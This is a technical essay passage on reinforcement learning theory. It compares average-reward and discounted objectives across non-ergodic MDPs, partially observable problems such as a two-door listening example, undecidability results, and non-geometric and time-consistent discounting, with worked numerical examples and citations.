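Naik and colleagues assume that the state distribution converges to the same stationary distribution from every starting state, and they describe the conditions for this as mild. The assumption is reasonable for a data centre's cooling system, but it fails if we replace the coin toss in the x and y example with a rule that keeps the agent in its starting state forever.

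Always choosing x now averages 1 from A and 0 from B, and always choosing y averages 0 from A and 0.9 from B. Neither policy ranks above the other, so average reward gives only a partial order, and there is again no best representable policy. Discounting gives the same four numbers at every γ because the rewards are constant within each run.

Since the agent never moves, every distribution over A and B is stationary. The identity holds for all of them, so it can't determine which one to use. Dewanto and Gallagher write the identity with weights that depend on the start state, and in that form it holds in any finite MDP. But to give each policy a single score, we still need the probability of starting in each state. Always choosing x scores higher if the probability of starting in A is above 0.474. Naik and colleagues reject this kind of start-state weighting in the discounted objective.

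*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* defines the objective as the mean of the average rewards over a distribution of start states. It notes that a separate score for each start state or region could be more useful in some problems.

An absorbing state leads to a different failure. If every policy eventually ends in the same absorbing state, and the reward there is 0, the only stationary distribution gives that state all the weight. Both sides of the identity are then 0 for every policy and every γ, because the states in which the agent's choices could still have made a difference get no weight.

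Absorbing states also undermine the claim by Naik and colleagues that maximising average reward always identifies a meaningful best policy among those an agent can represent. Neural networks that choose actions through a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, give every action a positive probability. In the A → B example, A earns 1 per step, and B is absorbing and earns nothing. If ε is the probability of choosing "go" in A, the average reward from A is 1 when ε = 0 and 0 when ε > 0. Every policy that such a network can represent therefore has an average reward of 0, so this measure gives no reason to prefer ε = 0.0001 to ε = 0.5.

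The discounted value from A is (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), which changes smoothly with ε. At γ = 0.99, it is 0.02 for ε = 0.5, 0.50 for ε = 0.01 and 0.99 for ε = 0.0001. The bias also differs between the policies, since the expected total reward is 1/ε.

### Measuring from the start

A defender of average reward can reply that it needs a start distribution less often. In the coin-toss version of the example, the starting state stops mattering after one step, and average reward ranks x above y without any start weights. The discounted objective still needs them, since at γ = 0.9 it favours x only if the agent starts in A with probability above 0.237. Average reward needs start weights only when the start has permanent consequences, and then it is hard to see how any measure could rank restricted policies without some assumption about the start.

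Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, offers another reply. His example is an MDP with two loops of states, in which one policy averages 1 per step from the left loop and −1 from the right. He considers it convenient to rule out such cases by assumption. He writes that if an MDP consists of two disconnected parts, a learning algorithm would optimise for the part it found itself in, and the only difficulty is defining "optimal" formally. That answers the locked-door case if the agent's policies aren't restricted, but not the case of a one-way door, where the agent's actions determine which part it ends up in and it may learn only afterwards which part was better.

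Irreversibility also weakens the case against measuring discounted value from the start of an agent's life. An agent with a single life has an actual starting point, so each policy has one discounted value from there, which gives a total order over policies instead of a partial one. Naik and colleagues object that this overweights early life, but an early decision deserves a lot of weight when it can rule out most of the agent's possible futures, even if the agent never returns to the state in which it made that decision.

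The objection that discounting shortens the horizon still holds in non-ergodic worlds. At γ = 0.99, the delivery robot's discounted value from the start is higher for the route on which it will be destroyed. Measuring from the start solves the ranking problem but does not increase the weight given to distant rewards.

If the agent can represent every policy, Blackwell optimality avoids both problems in a finite MDP. Some policy is Blackwell-optimal from every starting state, whether or not the MDP is ergodic, and it has the highest bias among the policies that maximise average reward. But the agent still doesn't know the critical discount factor, a restricted set of policies may again contain none that is best from every starting state, and raising γ makes no difference in the locked-door example.

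Discounting also has practical advantages that don't depend on ergodicity. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the theory of discounting holds for every class of MDP, whereas average-reward methods must assume or estimate the class. A standard update of the discounted values multiplies any error by at most γ. The corresponding average-reward update may not shrink the error at all, and Zurek and Chen add that its solution is not unique.

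### Where the debate stands

Much of the recent literature repeats the 2019 objections to discounting in continuing tasks. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, cite its incompatibility with function approximation, its instability near γ = 1 and the unknown critical discount factor. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) calls discounting a "crutch", because researchers train agents on a discounted sum but usually judge them by total or average reward. *EVAL* (2025) also proposes an average-reward method but describes discounting as a useful proxy. None of these criticisms depends on irreversible loss. Baumann and colleagues regard the connection between discounting, ergodicity and reinforcement learning as an open question.

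Naik and Sutton, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, have helped make large discount factors more usable. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) treats γ as a setting of the algorithm and subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward. Its example is a loop of three states that gives a reward of 3 on one of its steps, for an average of 1. Without the factor 1 − γ, the discounted values at γ = 0.99 are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. A learner has to estimate these values accurately to distinguish states that differ by only 1 or 2. After centering, the values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

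A test of reward centering used Q-learning on a queue in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs of different priorities. At γ = 0.999, centering reduced the typical size of the learned values from 1,434 to 0.51. It also prevented the drop in performance that occurred at large discount factors without it.

*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* extended the test to more algorithms and larger tasks. Centering helped in many of these tasks. Long-term performance still declined as γ approached 1, but much less sharply than without centering. Centering therefore reduces the instability that Naik and colleagues objected to in 2019 but does not eliminate it.

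Centering works because the large part of the discounted value, g/(1 − γ), is the same in every state. When a loss is permanent, this part differs between states. In the A → B example with γ = 0.99, the best unnormalised value is 100 in A and 0 in B. Subtracting a single constant from both leaves the gap of 100, and at γ = 0.999 the gap is 1,000. The convergence proof for Q-learning with centering excludes such cases because it assumes that the chain produced by the agent's exploration is irreducible.

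### What average-reward algorithms still assume

Average-reward algorithms often rely on a single average too. Differential Q-learning, which Naik developed with Wan and Sutton, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the relative value of each action and an estimate R of the average reward. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it calculates the error

δ = r − R + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and moves both Q(s, a) and R by a small fraction of δ. The older RVI Q-learning takes its estimate of the average from the values of chosen reference states and actions, and it can learn slowly if the agent rarely visits them. Differential Q-learning needs no reference.

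Since there is only one R for the whole environment, the best average reward must be the same in every state. Naik ensures this by assuming that the MDP is communicating. But one of his examples of a continuing problem is a Mars rover that hits a rock, damages a sensor and has to use the damaged sensor on all later excursions. If nobody can repair the sensor, the MDP is not communicating.

Kazemi and colleagues avoid irreversible failure by restricting the agent's goals. The agent should satisfy a formal specification of its behaviour over an endless run, and they only allow specifications that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, such as "keep returning to the charging dock". This excludes goals like "never break the vase". Even with this restriction, tracking the agent's progress towards the goal adds states to the MDP, and some of these can become unreachable even if the original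 environment was communicating. They design the tracking to prevent this, and their guarantees cover communicating and weakly communicating environments.

The environments in the experiments were also chosen to be recoverable. For its tasks without resets, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* used only weakly communicating environments, on the grounds that otherwise no algorithm can guarantee the quality of the learned policy. This excluded Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that can't get up after a fall. The simulated Ant was given a wider range of leg movement so that it could right itself after flipping over.

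Even so, the agents often got stuck. In HumanoidStandup, where a robot must get up from the floor, one algorithm stayed in a small region with low rewards for a long time, although a way out existed. Adding rare random resets raised the final reward rate of another algorithm, soft actor-critic, by 201%, measured relative to a random policy. An environment can thus be ergodic in the weak sense while the agent explores too poorly to benefit from it.

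Two works from 2026 deal directly with multichain MDPs. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* derives the gradient of a policy's average reward. For states that the agent keeps revisiting, the formula weights each state by its long-run share of time, as in the ergodic case. For transient states, it uses the expected number of visits and the average reward that follows each action. The term for transient states is zero in a unichain MDP. In a multichain MDP, it accounts for the choices that determine where the agent ends up, which the stationary distribution leaves out.

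The method searches only among policies that give every action a positive probability, and it guarantees a result close to the best of these. That guarantee is worthless in the A → B example, where the best such policy averages 0 from A while "always stay" averages 1. The test problems don't have such a large gap. In Toll Collector, which has ten states, the best average reward is 1, and the best policy that gives every action a probability of at least 0.001 averages 0.998. When the transition probabilities are unknown, the method also needs a generative model, a simulator that can produce the next state for any state and action.

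Yu and Heidt observe that much recent work on average reward still reduces the problem to discounted ones with γ close to 1. Their own algorithms avoid this reduction, but they require knowledge of which states each action can lead to. They also require data from all the relevant parts of the environment, which may take several runs or a simulator to collect, because an agent can't return to some regions within a single run once it has left them. Yu and Heidt suggest that an agent could in principle learn the possible transitions by exploring, but an agent with only one run might discover that a transition is irreversible only after making it.

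## What changes when the agent cannot observe the full state?

So far the agent has always seen which state it was in, even if it didn't know where its actions would lead. In a POMDP it has to work out from its history how likely each state is. These probabilities form its belief state, or belief for short.

### From observations to beliefs

Take the machine that breaks down with probability 0.1 per step when it works and recovers with probability 0.3 when it is broken. Suppose the agent sees only a warning light, which is on 80% of the time when the machine is broken and 20% of the time when it works. Let b be the agent's probability that the machine works. At each step, the agent first allows for a possible breakdown or repair, which changes b to

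0.9b + 0.3(1 − b) = 0.3 + 0.6b.

It then applies Bayes' rule to what the light shows. If b is 0.75, the first calculation leaves it unchanged. If the light comes on, "working and on" has probability 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 and "broken and on" has probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, so b falls to 0.15/0.35 ≈ 0.43. At the next step, b rises to 0.83 if the light goes off and falls to 0.24 if it stays on.

In general, after action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

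b′(s′) = P(o | s′) Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o),

where the sum runs over the old states s, and dividing by P(o) makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The agent needs only the old belief, the action and the new observation to compute its new belief. The belief is therefore the state of a new, fully observed MDP, in which the reward for an action is its expected reward under the belief. Kara and Yüksel (2024) call this the belief MDP in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*. An optimal policy for the belief MDP is also optimal for the original problem.

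But the belief MDP has infinitely many states, because b can be any number between 0 and 1 even though the machine has only two states. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2002), in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, point out that with finitely many actions and observations, the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs at each step. Over an endless run it can still reach infinitely many, and a belief may never recur exactly even if the machine keeps returning to both states.

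This matters most for average reward, because an infinite MDP may have no best policy, as with the agent that kept waiting to flip its switch. Theorems for infinite MDPs usually assume a condition on which states the process keeps returning to. Rosenberg and colleagues note that when those states are beliefs, it can be hard to tell what the condition requires of the underlying POMDP.

### Two doors

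Suppose an agent can enter one of two doors but can't come back out. Behind one door it would earn 1 per step forever, and behind the other it would earn nothing. Each door is equally likely to be the rewarding one. Before choosing, the agent can listen as often as it likes. Each listen takes one step, earns nothing and correctly identifies the rewarding door with probability 0.85, independently of the other listens.

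A report for the left door cancels a report for the right door, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Each extra report in the lead multiplies the odds in favor of the leading door by 0.85/0.15 = 17/3. If a door leads by n reports, the probability that it is the correct one is therefore 1/(1 + (3/17)^n).

Suppose the agent opens a door as soon as that door leads by n. It will listen for only a finite time, so its average reward is simply the probability that it chooses correctly. Its discounted value at the start is

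V_n = 1/(λ₁^n + λ₂^n),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two solutions of 0.85γλ² − λ + 0.15γ = 0. For n = 1 this gives 0.85γ, as it should, because the agent listens once and is right with probability 0.85.

| Lead at which the agent opens | Average reward | Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Discounted, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (opens at once) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.842 | 0.849 |
| 2 | 0.9698 | 0.944 | 0.967 |
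| 3 | 0.9945 | 0.953 | 0.990 |
| 4 | 0.9990 | 0.944 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Never opens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At γ = 0.99, the agent should open a door once the lead reaches three, which takes 4.2 listens on average. With a lead of two, opening is worth 0.970 and waiting for a lead of three is worth 0.979. With a lead of three, opening is worth 0.9945, while listening again is worth at most 0.99 because it delays all rewards by a step. At γ = 0.999 the best lead is four, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

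Under average reward, a larger lead is always better because the extra listening doesn't lower the average. However large the lead, the agent is never certain, so its average is always below 1. If it listens forever, it earns 0. Therefore, no policy is optimal. The switch example had the same problem but needed infinitely many states. This one has only four: the correct door is on the left, it is on the right, the agent is behind the correct door, or the agent is behind the wrong one.

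If the agent could see which door was right, it would open that door immediately and earn 1 per step. The difficulty also disappears if the agent can't see which door is right but can see its rewards and switch doors. It can then try a door and switch after one step without reward, which gives an average of 1 and a discounted value of 0.995 at γ = 0.99.

Rosenberg and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't see its rewards either, but an optimal policy still exists if the agent can reverse its choice of door. The agent can stay behind the door that the evidence so far favors and go back to listen only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. With probability 1, the evidence eventually favors the right door permanently. Listening takes up only about √m of the first m steps, so the average reward is 1. The original version has no optimal policy because the agent must commit permanently while it is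 still unsure, and because average reward doesn't penalize delay.

### Near-optimal policies

Rosenberg and colleagues proved that in every finite POMDP, for any margin ε > 0, some policy is within ε of the best expected average reward over the first m steps for every large enough m. The same policy is also within ε of the best discounted value for every γ close enough to 1. In the two-door problem, waiting for a lead of three achieves this for ε = 0.01. An agent that accepts a loss of 0.01 per step therefore doesn't need to know its exact lifetime or discount factor if its horizon is long enough.

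This guarantee does not hold for infinite MDPs in general. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an example by Lehrer and Sorin in which the best average over m steps and the best discounted value tend to different limits, so no policy can be nearly optimal for both. Belief MDPs avoid this problem because an agent that follows the same policy from two similar beliefs gets similar average rewards in expectation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected averages differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between the two beliefs' probabilities, for any number of steps. The proof can therefore divide the beliefs into finitely many groups and treat the beliefs in each group as nearly the same.

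Unlike a finite MDP, a finite POMDP may have no Blackwell-optimal policy. Rosenberg and colleagues show this with a problem we can picture as a stuck lid. A push opens the lid with probability 1/2 and earns nothing. A grab earns 1 if the lid is open and 0 if it is closed. The lid stays open once it has opened, and the agent receives no information about whether it is open.

After k pushes, the lid is still closed with probability 2^(−k), so pushing k times and then grabbing forever gives an average reward of 1 − 2^(−k), which increases with k. Pushing forever earns 0. Any other policy pushes right after a grab at some point, and swapping the two would raise its discounted value for γ close to 1, because the earlier push makes the grab more likely to succeed. So for every policy, another policy does better at some γ arbitrarily close to 1.

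In the lid example, unlike the two doors, some policy attains the best possible average reward. The agent can push less and less often, so that in the long run it becomes certain that the lid is open while the share of time it spends pushing falls to zero, which gives an average of 1. A deterministic policy must track time as well as the agent's belief to do this, because a grab leaves the belief unchanged and a policy based on belief alone would repeat its first grab forever. A randomised policy can do it without tracking time, by pushing with a probability that shrinks as the agent becomes more confident that the lid is open.

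Rosenberg and colleagues left open whether a single policy can always be near-optimal for every ε, as the policy of ever rarer pushes is. The two-door problem shows that the answer is no, because such a policy would need an average of 1 there. An agent that never opens a door earns 0, and an agent that ever opens one has some chance of being wrong, which keeps its expected average below 1.

Under discounting, every finite POMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the agent's belief. Kara and Yüksel prove that optimal policies also exist for a much wider class of discounted problems, provided that rewards and belief updates vary continuously. For average reward, they prove that if the belief update tends to bring different starting beliefs closer together strongly enough, an optimal policy exists and its average is the same from every start. Under weaker continuity conditions, an optimal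 policy also exists, but possibly only for some starting beliefs. In the two-door problem, for example, an agent has an optimal policy if it already knows the right door, but not if it starts from even odds.

### How much the agent has to remember

Keeping an exact belief requires a model of the environment, and the stored probabilities may need ever more digits. The opposite extreme is a memoryless policy, which chooses an action from the latest observation alone. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, studied what such policies can achieve. In one of their examples, two hidden states look identical. In the first state, action A earns R and leads to the second state, while B loses R and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state the two actions swap roles. With R = 1, the results are:

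| Policy | Average reward | Discounted value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | −1 | −0.98 at best |
| A or B by coin toss | 0 | 0 |
| A and B in turn | 1 | 0.98 at worst |
| Best policy for an agent that sees the state | 1 | 1 |

Randomising never beats the best deterministic policy in an MDP, but it does in this example, because an agent that always takes the same action gets stuck in a state where that action is wrong. Alternating between actions is better still, although the agent must remember its last action to do so. Since R can be any size, the gaps between these policies can be arbitrarily large.

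Singh and colleagues also found that discounting gives no clear definition of the best memoryless policy, because it can leave two policies unranked, as it did with x and y under the coarse formula. They recommended average reward instead, and derived the identity linking the two measures that Naik and colleagues used 25 years later. But they assumed that every stationary policy produces an ergodic chain, which excludes the two-door example. They also called their definition of optimality somewhat arbitrary, because it excludes policies with memory only to save computation.

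The best policy is hard to find even when the agent has no memory. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means no known method solves all such problems in reasonable time. It adds that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks.

At the two doors, the best memoryless policy opens the door named in the latest report and averages 0.85. Waiting for a lead of three raises the average to 0.9945 and requires the agent to distinguish only five leads, from two for the left door to two for the right. With more memory, the agent can get arbitrarily close to 1. More generally, Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019), in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, proved that for every finite POMDP and every ε > 0, some policy with a finite number of memory states comes within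 ε of the best average reward.

The theorem does not assume ergodicity. It builds on a result by Venel and Ziliotto, which shows that after a finite opening phase the agent can, with high probability, get close to a belief from which its prospects are, on average, nearly as good as they were at the start. From that belief, some policy produces an average reward that converges in every run to a number determined by the hidden state when the policy starts. The agent can group the hidden states by this number and track only which states each group could have reached since. It can discard the exact probabilities because there are only finitely many combinations to remember.

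The agent does need to track the groups separately, as a small example in the same work shows. The environment switches between two hidden states at every step, and the agent starts with probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 for them. There are two actions, each right in only one of the states. An agent that remembers only which states are possible earns 1/2 per step, because both states are always possible. An agent that remembers which state is currently more likely earns 3/4 per step.

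A finite memory is more useful than a record of the last k steps. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a POMDP with five states in which an initial signal reveals which of two subsystems the agent has entered. The subsystems require different behaviour but can produce the same observations for any length of time. The POMDP also has a state with reward 0 and no exit. An agent that remembers the first signal can average 5/6, but one that remembers only the last k steps eventually loses that signal and can average at most 1/2, however large k is. If the agent receives no informative observations, a fixed sequence of actions that eventually repeats is enough to come within ε of the best average.

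### What a computer can work out

Even when a good finite-memory policy exists, it may be impossible to determine how good the best one is. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) showed that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every finite POMDP and every threshold, whether some policy exceeds the threshold. This holds for both average and discounted reward. A longer version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, attributes the result to combining an infinite or indefinite horizon with only probabilistic information about the state. Efficient algorithms do exist for finite MDPs that the agent observes fully.

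The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random after each one. No algorithm can decide in general whether some string makes such a machine end in an accepting state with a probability above a given threshold. The machine becomes an average-reward problem if the symbols are the actions of an agent that observes nothing and has one extra, final action, "stop". Stopping in an accepting state earns a reward of 1 on every later step, and stopping in any other state earns 0 on every later step. The highest average reward the agent can approach is then the highest probability of acceptance that any string can approach. As with the two doors, the agent makes one irreversible choice without knowing the state.

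Rote's *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* shows that the question is undecidable even for a fixed automaton with seven states and five symbols, where only the starting probabilities vary.

The two measures differ when an approximate answer is enough. At γ = 0.99, everything after step 459 carries less than 1% of the total weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a computer can ignore those later steps, work through the finitely many possible histories before them, and find the best discounted value to within 0.01. This calculation is certain to end, but there are far too many histories to complete it in practice. A smaller error only requires a later cutoff. The threshold question remains undecidable because no approximation can confirm that the value lies exactly on the threshold.

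Average reward has no such cutoff, since every finite stretch of the run has zero weight. Chatterjee and colleagues note that approximating the best average reward is undecidable even when the agent observes nothing. Their finite-memory theorem does allow a one-sided test, in which a program calculates the average reward of each finite-memory policy in turn. If the best average exceeds the threshold by some margin, the program will eventually find a policy that proves it. Otherwise, it will run forever, and no one watching can be sure that the next policy won't succeed.

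Ergodicity restores the approximation, at least for agents that observe nothing. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie et al., 2024) requires that every sufficiently long sequence of actions make the starting state irrelevant. It measures how fast this happens by comparing where the process would go next from different states. For the machine, this gives the familiar factor of 0.6, by which the effect of the starting state is multiplied at each step. At the two doors, listening doesn't move the prize, so the factor is 1 and the starting state still matters however long the agent listens.

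When old differences fade in this way, a finite MDP can approximate the infinite belief MDP, and an algorithm can compute the best average reward to any required accuracy. No algorithm can decide whether the exact value exceeds a threshold, though, so irreversible choices are not the cause of this undecidability.

### Learning from a window of recent steps

An agent that doesn't know the POMDP can't calculate its belief. It can instead treat the last N observations and actions as the state and run ordinary Q-learning on them. Kara and Yüksel report that this converges under discounting if the hidden state and the agent's actions have stable long-run frequencies during exploration and every window keeps recurring. The quality of the resulting policy depends on filter stability, which means that two observers who start with different beliefs but see the same observations come to agree, so what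 happened before the window hardly matters.

The condition they give for this combines two overlaps. For the machine, the chances of working or being broken at the next step are 0.9 and 0.1 if it works now, and 0.3 and 0.7 if it is broken. Adding the smaller number of each pair gives an overlap of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The warning light's probabilities in the two states also overlap by 0.4. The expected disagreement between the observers shrinks at each step by at least the factor

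(1 − 0.4)(2 − 0.4) = 0.96.

Since this factor is below 1, longer windows are guaranteed to bring the policy closer to the optimum, but the guarantee is weak. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the loss falls below 0.01 only when the window is about 260 steps long, and no table could hold an entry for every such window. Much shorter windows may work well in practice, but the bound doesn't establish this. For the two doors, the same formula gives (1 − 0)(2 − 0.3) = 1.7, which is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The prize never moves, so old reports about it stay relevant, and an agent that forgets them loses useful information.

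Kara and Yüksel describe learning under average reward as significantly more challenging than under discounted reward. The usual proofs for MDPs rely on strong ergodicity conditions that don't suit beliefs about the hidden state. Even in an MDP, the average-reward update may not shrink errors. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) addresses this by pulling the learned policy towards a reference policy that is known to mix, so that the influence of the starting state fades within a fixed number of steps. This also biases the result away from the policy with the highest reward.

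*Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) studies an agent that knows how observations depend on states but has to learn how its actions change the states. The total reward it loses by having to learn grows roughly like the square root of the number of steps T, so the average loss per step approaches zero. The agent learns from pairs of consecutive actions and observations. The proof assumes geometric ergodicity, meaning the effect of the hidden starting state fades exponentially.

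*From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) examines when a model that predicts observations well must also have the right probabilities for the hidden states. Its guarantee for finite amounts of data assumes, among other things, that the agent keeps trying every action and that the hidden state forms an ergodic chain under the agent's policy. These two conditions cannot both hold in the two-door problem, because an agent that keeps trying every action will soon open a door, and after that the hidden state never changes again.

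## When do average reward and discounted reward give the same value?

Hutter compares average and discounted reward without assuming anything about the environment, whereas the learning guarantees for hidden states all required some form of ergodicity. He looks only at the sequence of rewards r_1, r_2, … that an agent receives, which may come from an MDP, a POMDP or an environment that never repeats itself. The rewards must be bounded, and we can take the bounds to be 0 and 1. He studies how the average reward over the first m steps, U_m, behaves as m grows, and how the discounted value from step k onward, V_k, behaves as k grows. He allows many kinds of discounting besides geometric.

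### Weights that stay with the calendar

Hutter gives every step i its own weight γ_i. (With a subscript, γ_i is a weight. Without one, γ is still the factor in geometric discounting.) The weights must have a finite total. Let Γ_k = γ_k + γ_(k+1) + … be the weight that remains from step k onward. The discounted value is then

V_k = (1/Γ_k) Σ γ_i r_i, where i runs from k to infinity.

Dividing by Γ_k normalizes the value, as the factor 1 − γ did earlier, and if γ_i = γ^i, the formula reduces to the one for geometric discounting. Without this division, V_k would shrink to zero in every environment as k grows, because the remaining weight shrinks to zero.

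The effective horizon is still the number of steps after which at most half of the weight remains, but it can now change with k. Hutter's proofs use a related quantity, the quasi-horizon Γ_k/γ_k, which is the number of steps the remaining weight would last if every step used up as much weight as step k.

| Discount | Weight of step k | Γ_k | Effective horizon | Quasi-horizon | Effective horizon at steps 100 and 10,000 |
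|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^k | γ^k/(1 − γ) | ln(1/2)/ln γ | 1/(1 − γ) | 69 and 69 (γ = 0.99) |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1/k | k | k + 1 | 100 and 10,000 |
| Power | k^(−1−ε) | about k^(−ε)/ε | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | about k/ε | 300 and 30,000 (ε = 0.5) |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | about 1/ln k | about k² | about k ln k | about 10,000 and 100 million |

Of the discounts in the table, only geometric discounting has a constant horizon. Under quadratic discounting, the horizon equals the agent's current age. Near-harmonic weights shrink almost as slowly as the definition allows, because the harmonic weights 1/k have an infinite sum.

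The quasi-horizon in Hutter's proofs is also related to how impatient a discounter is. *General limit value in Dynamic Programming* (2013) measures the impatience of a set of weights as the sum of the absolute changes from each weight to the next. If the weights sum to 1 and never increase, this total equals the first weight. For V_k, the first weight is γ_k/Γ_k, the reciprocal of the quasi-horizon. A quadratic discounter's impatience at step k is therefore 1/(k + 1), which decreases as the agent ages.

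### Why the agent does not change its mind

Economists and psychologists have long used non-geometric weights, but they usually base them on a reward's delay from the present rather than its date, so the weight on a given reward changes as its date approaches. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a familiar example of how this can reverse preferences. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on the thirtieth day they prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day.

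Hyperbolic weights, such as 1/(1 + d) for a reward d days away, reproduce this reversal. On day 0, the $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44 and the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23, so the person plans to wait. On day 30, the $110 is worth 55 and the $100 is worth 100, so the person takes the $100. If we instead fix the weights of days 30 and 31 permanently at 1/31 and 1/32, the $110 is still worth 3.44 and the $100 is still worth 3.23 on day 30, so the person keeps to the plan.

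Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent sticks to its plans in every environment exactly when the weights it uses at age k for the steps still to come are a constant multiple of the weights it gave those steps at age 1. If the ratio between two steps' weights changed as the agent aged, its preference between a reward at one step and a reward at the other would flip for some reward sizes. For sliding weights, the condition means that each extra step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. Geometric weights are therefore the only sliding weights that keep plans consistent, a result that goes back to Strotz in 1955.

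An agent that keeps changing its plans may never collect any reward. Suppose it can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward is worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. An agent that considers only the current step and the next, weighting both equally, plans at step 1 to wait and collect 2/3 at step 2. At step 2 it sees that it could get 3/4 at step 3, so it waits again, and it goes on waiting forever. Programs that play chess with a fixed search depth plan in this way, although Lattimore and Hutter note that serious failures seem rare in games, probably because few games have such rewards. Lengthening the planning window as the agent ages is not a safe remedy. Hutter warned in 2002 that planning at each step k up to step k² can lead to very poor performance.

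An agent that knows it will change its mind could treat its future selves as opponents in a game. Lattimore and Hutter show that this game always has an equilibrium, a policy from which no single self gains by deviating. There can be more than one, as in the waiting example, which has two. In one, the selves at odd steps would collect, so the agent gets 1/2. In the other, the selves at even steps would collect, so it gets 2/3. Small inconsistencies do little harm, because the loss is at most about the sum of the differences between the weights used at successive steps. For example, rounding errors in γ can't cause endless delay.

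Calendar weights also have a drawback, which involves three properties of preferences that Halevy (2015) distinguishes in *Time Consistency*. Preferences are stationary if moving two payments later by the same amount doesn't change today's ranking of them. They are time invariant if the ranking depends only on the delays and not on the date. They are time consistent if the ranking of two dated payments stays the same as the dates approach. Any two of these properties imply the third. With non-geometric calendar weights, preferences are time consistent, so they can be neither stationary nor time invariant. With non-geometric sliding weights, they are only time invariant. Some people's choices do seem to fit calendar weights. In Halevy's experiments with students, more than half made time-consistent choices, and about a quarter of these choices were not stationary.

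For an artificial agent, losing time invariance means that its age becomes part of its situation. It may act differently at steps 500 and 5,000 in the same state of the same MDP. Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, classify discounts by what they do to the standard algorithms, which calculate the value at one step from the value at the next. Under calendar weights this recursion survives:

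V_k = (γ_k r_k + Γ_(k+1) V_(k+1)) / Γ_k.

But the policy must depend on time, so methods that look for a single stationary policy no longer work. If the weights are non-geometric and slide forward with the current time step, the value at one step can't even be computed recursively from the value at the next.

There is some evidence that consistency improves performance in practice. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, trained deep reinforcement learning agents with hyperbolic weights on 50 Atari games. The consistent agent counted time from the start of each game, and the inconsistent agent restarted the weights at every step. The consistent agent did better in 39 games, with a median gain of 18%, and kept a considerable advantage even when the inconsistent agent could see the time. Both agents used hyperbolic weights, so the comparison does not test whether these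 beat geometric ones. The consistent agent approximates its weights by a mixture of geometric ones, so over a very long run the largest γ in the mixture would dominate and the horizon would stop growing.

### Three reward sequences

Hutter tests the measures on sequences of ones and zeros. The alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … has an average of 1/2, but its V_k has no limit under geometric discounting. Under quadratic discounting, the first four values of V_k are 0.693, 0.386, 0.579 and 0.439, and by step 101 V_k is within 0.003 of 1/2. It gets closer to 1/2 because the horizon grows, so each single reward matters less.

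In the next sequence, the runs grow by one step each time: a single 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average again tends to 1/2, because each run becomes short compared with everything before it. The geometric V_k now swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1. For example, a run of 1,001 ones starts at step 500,501. At γ = 0.99, nearly all of the weight at that step falls within the run, so V_k is above 0.9999. At the start of the following run of zeros, V_k is below 0.0001. With quadratic discounting at step 500,501, half of the weight falls on the next 500,501 steps, which contain more than 400 runs, and V_k is within 0.001 of 1/2.

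In the earlier sequence whose runs double in length (1, 2, 4, 8, …), the average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 because each run, when it ends, makes up about half of the sequence so far. The quadratic V_k swings between the same two numbers. At the start of a run of ones, half of the remaining weight falls on that run, an eighth on the next run of ones, a thirty-second on the one after that, and so on, for a total of 2/3. At the start of a run of zeros, the same calculation gives 1/3.

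Near-harmonic discounting does give this sequence a limit of 1/2, because its horizon grows fast enough to cover more and more of the doubling runs. The remaining weight at step 2^j is roughly proportional to 1/j, so the doubling runs have about the same relative weights as single steps have under quadratic discounting. Convergence is extremely slow, however, and V_k gets within 0.003 of 1/2 only around the hundredth run, which starts near step 10^30.

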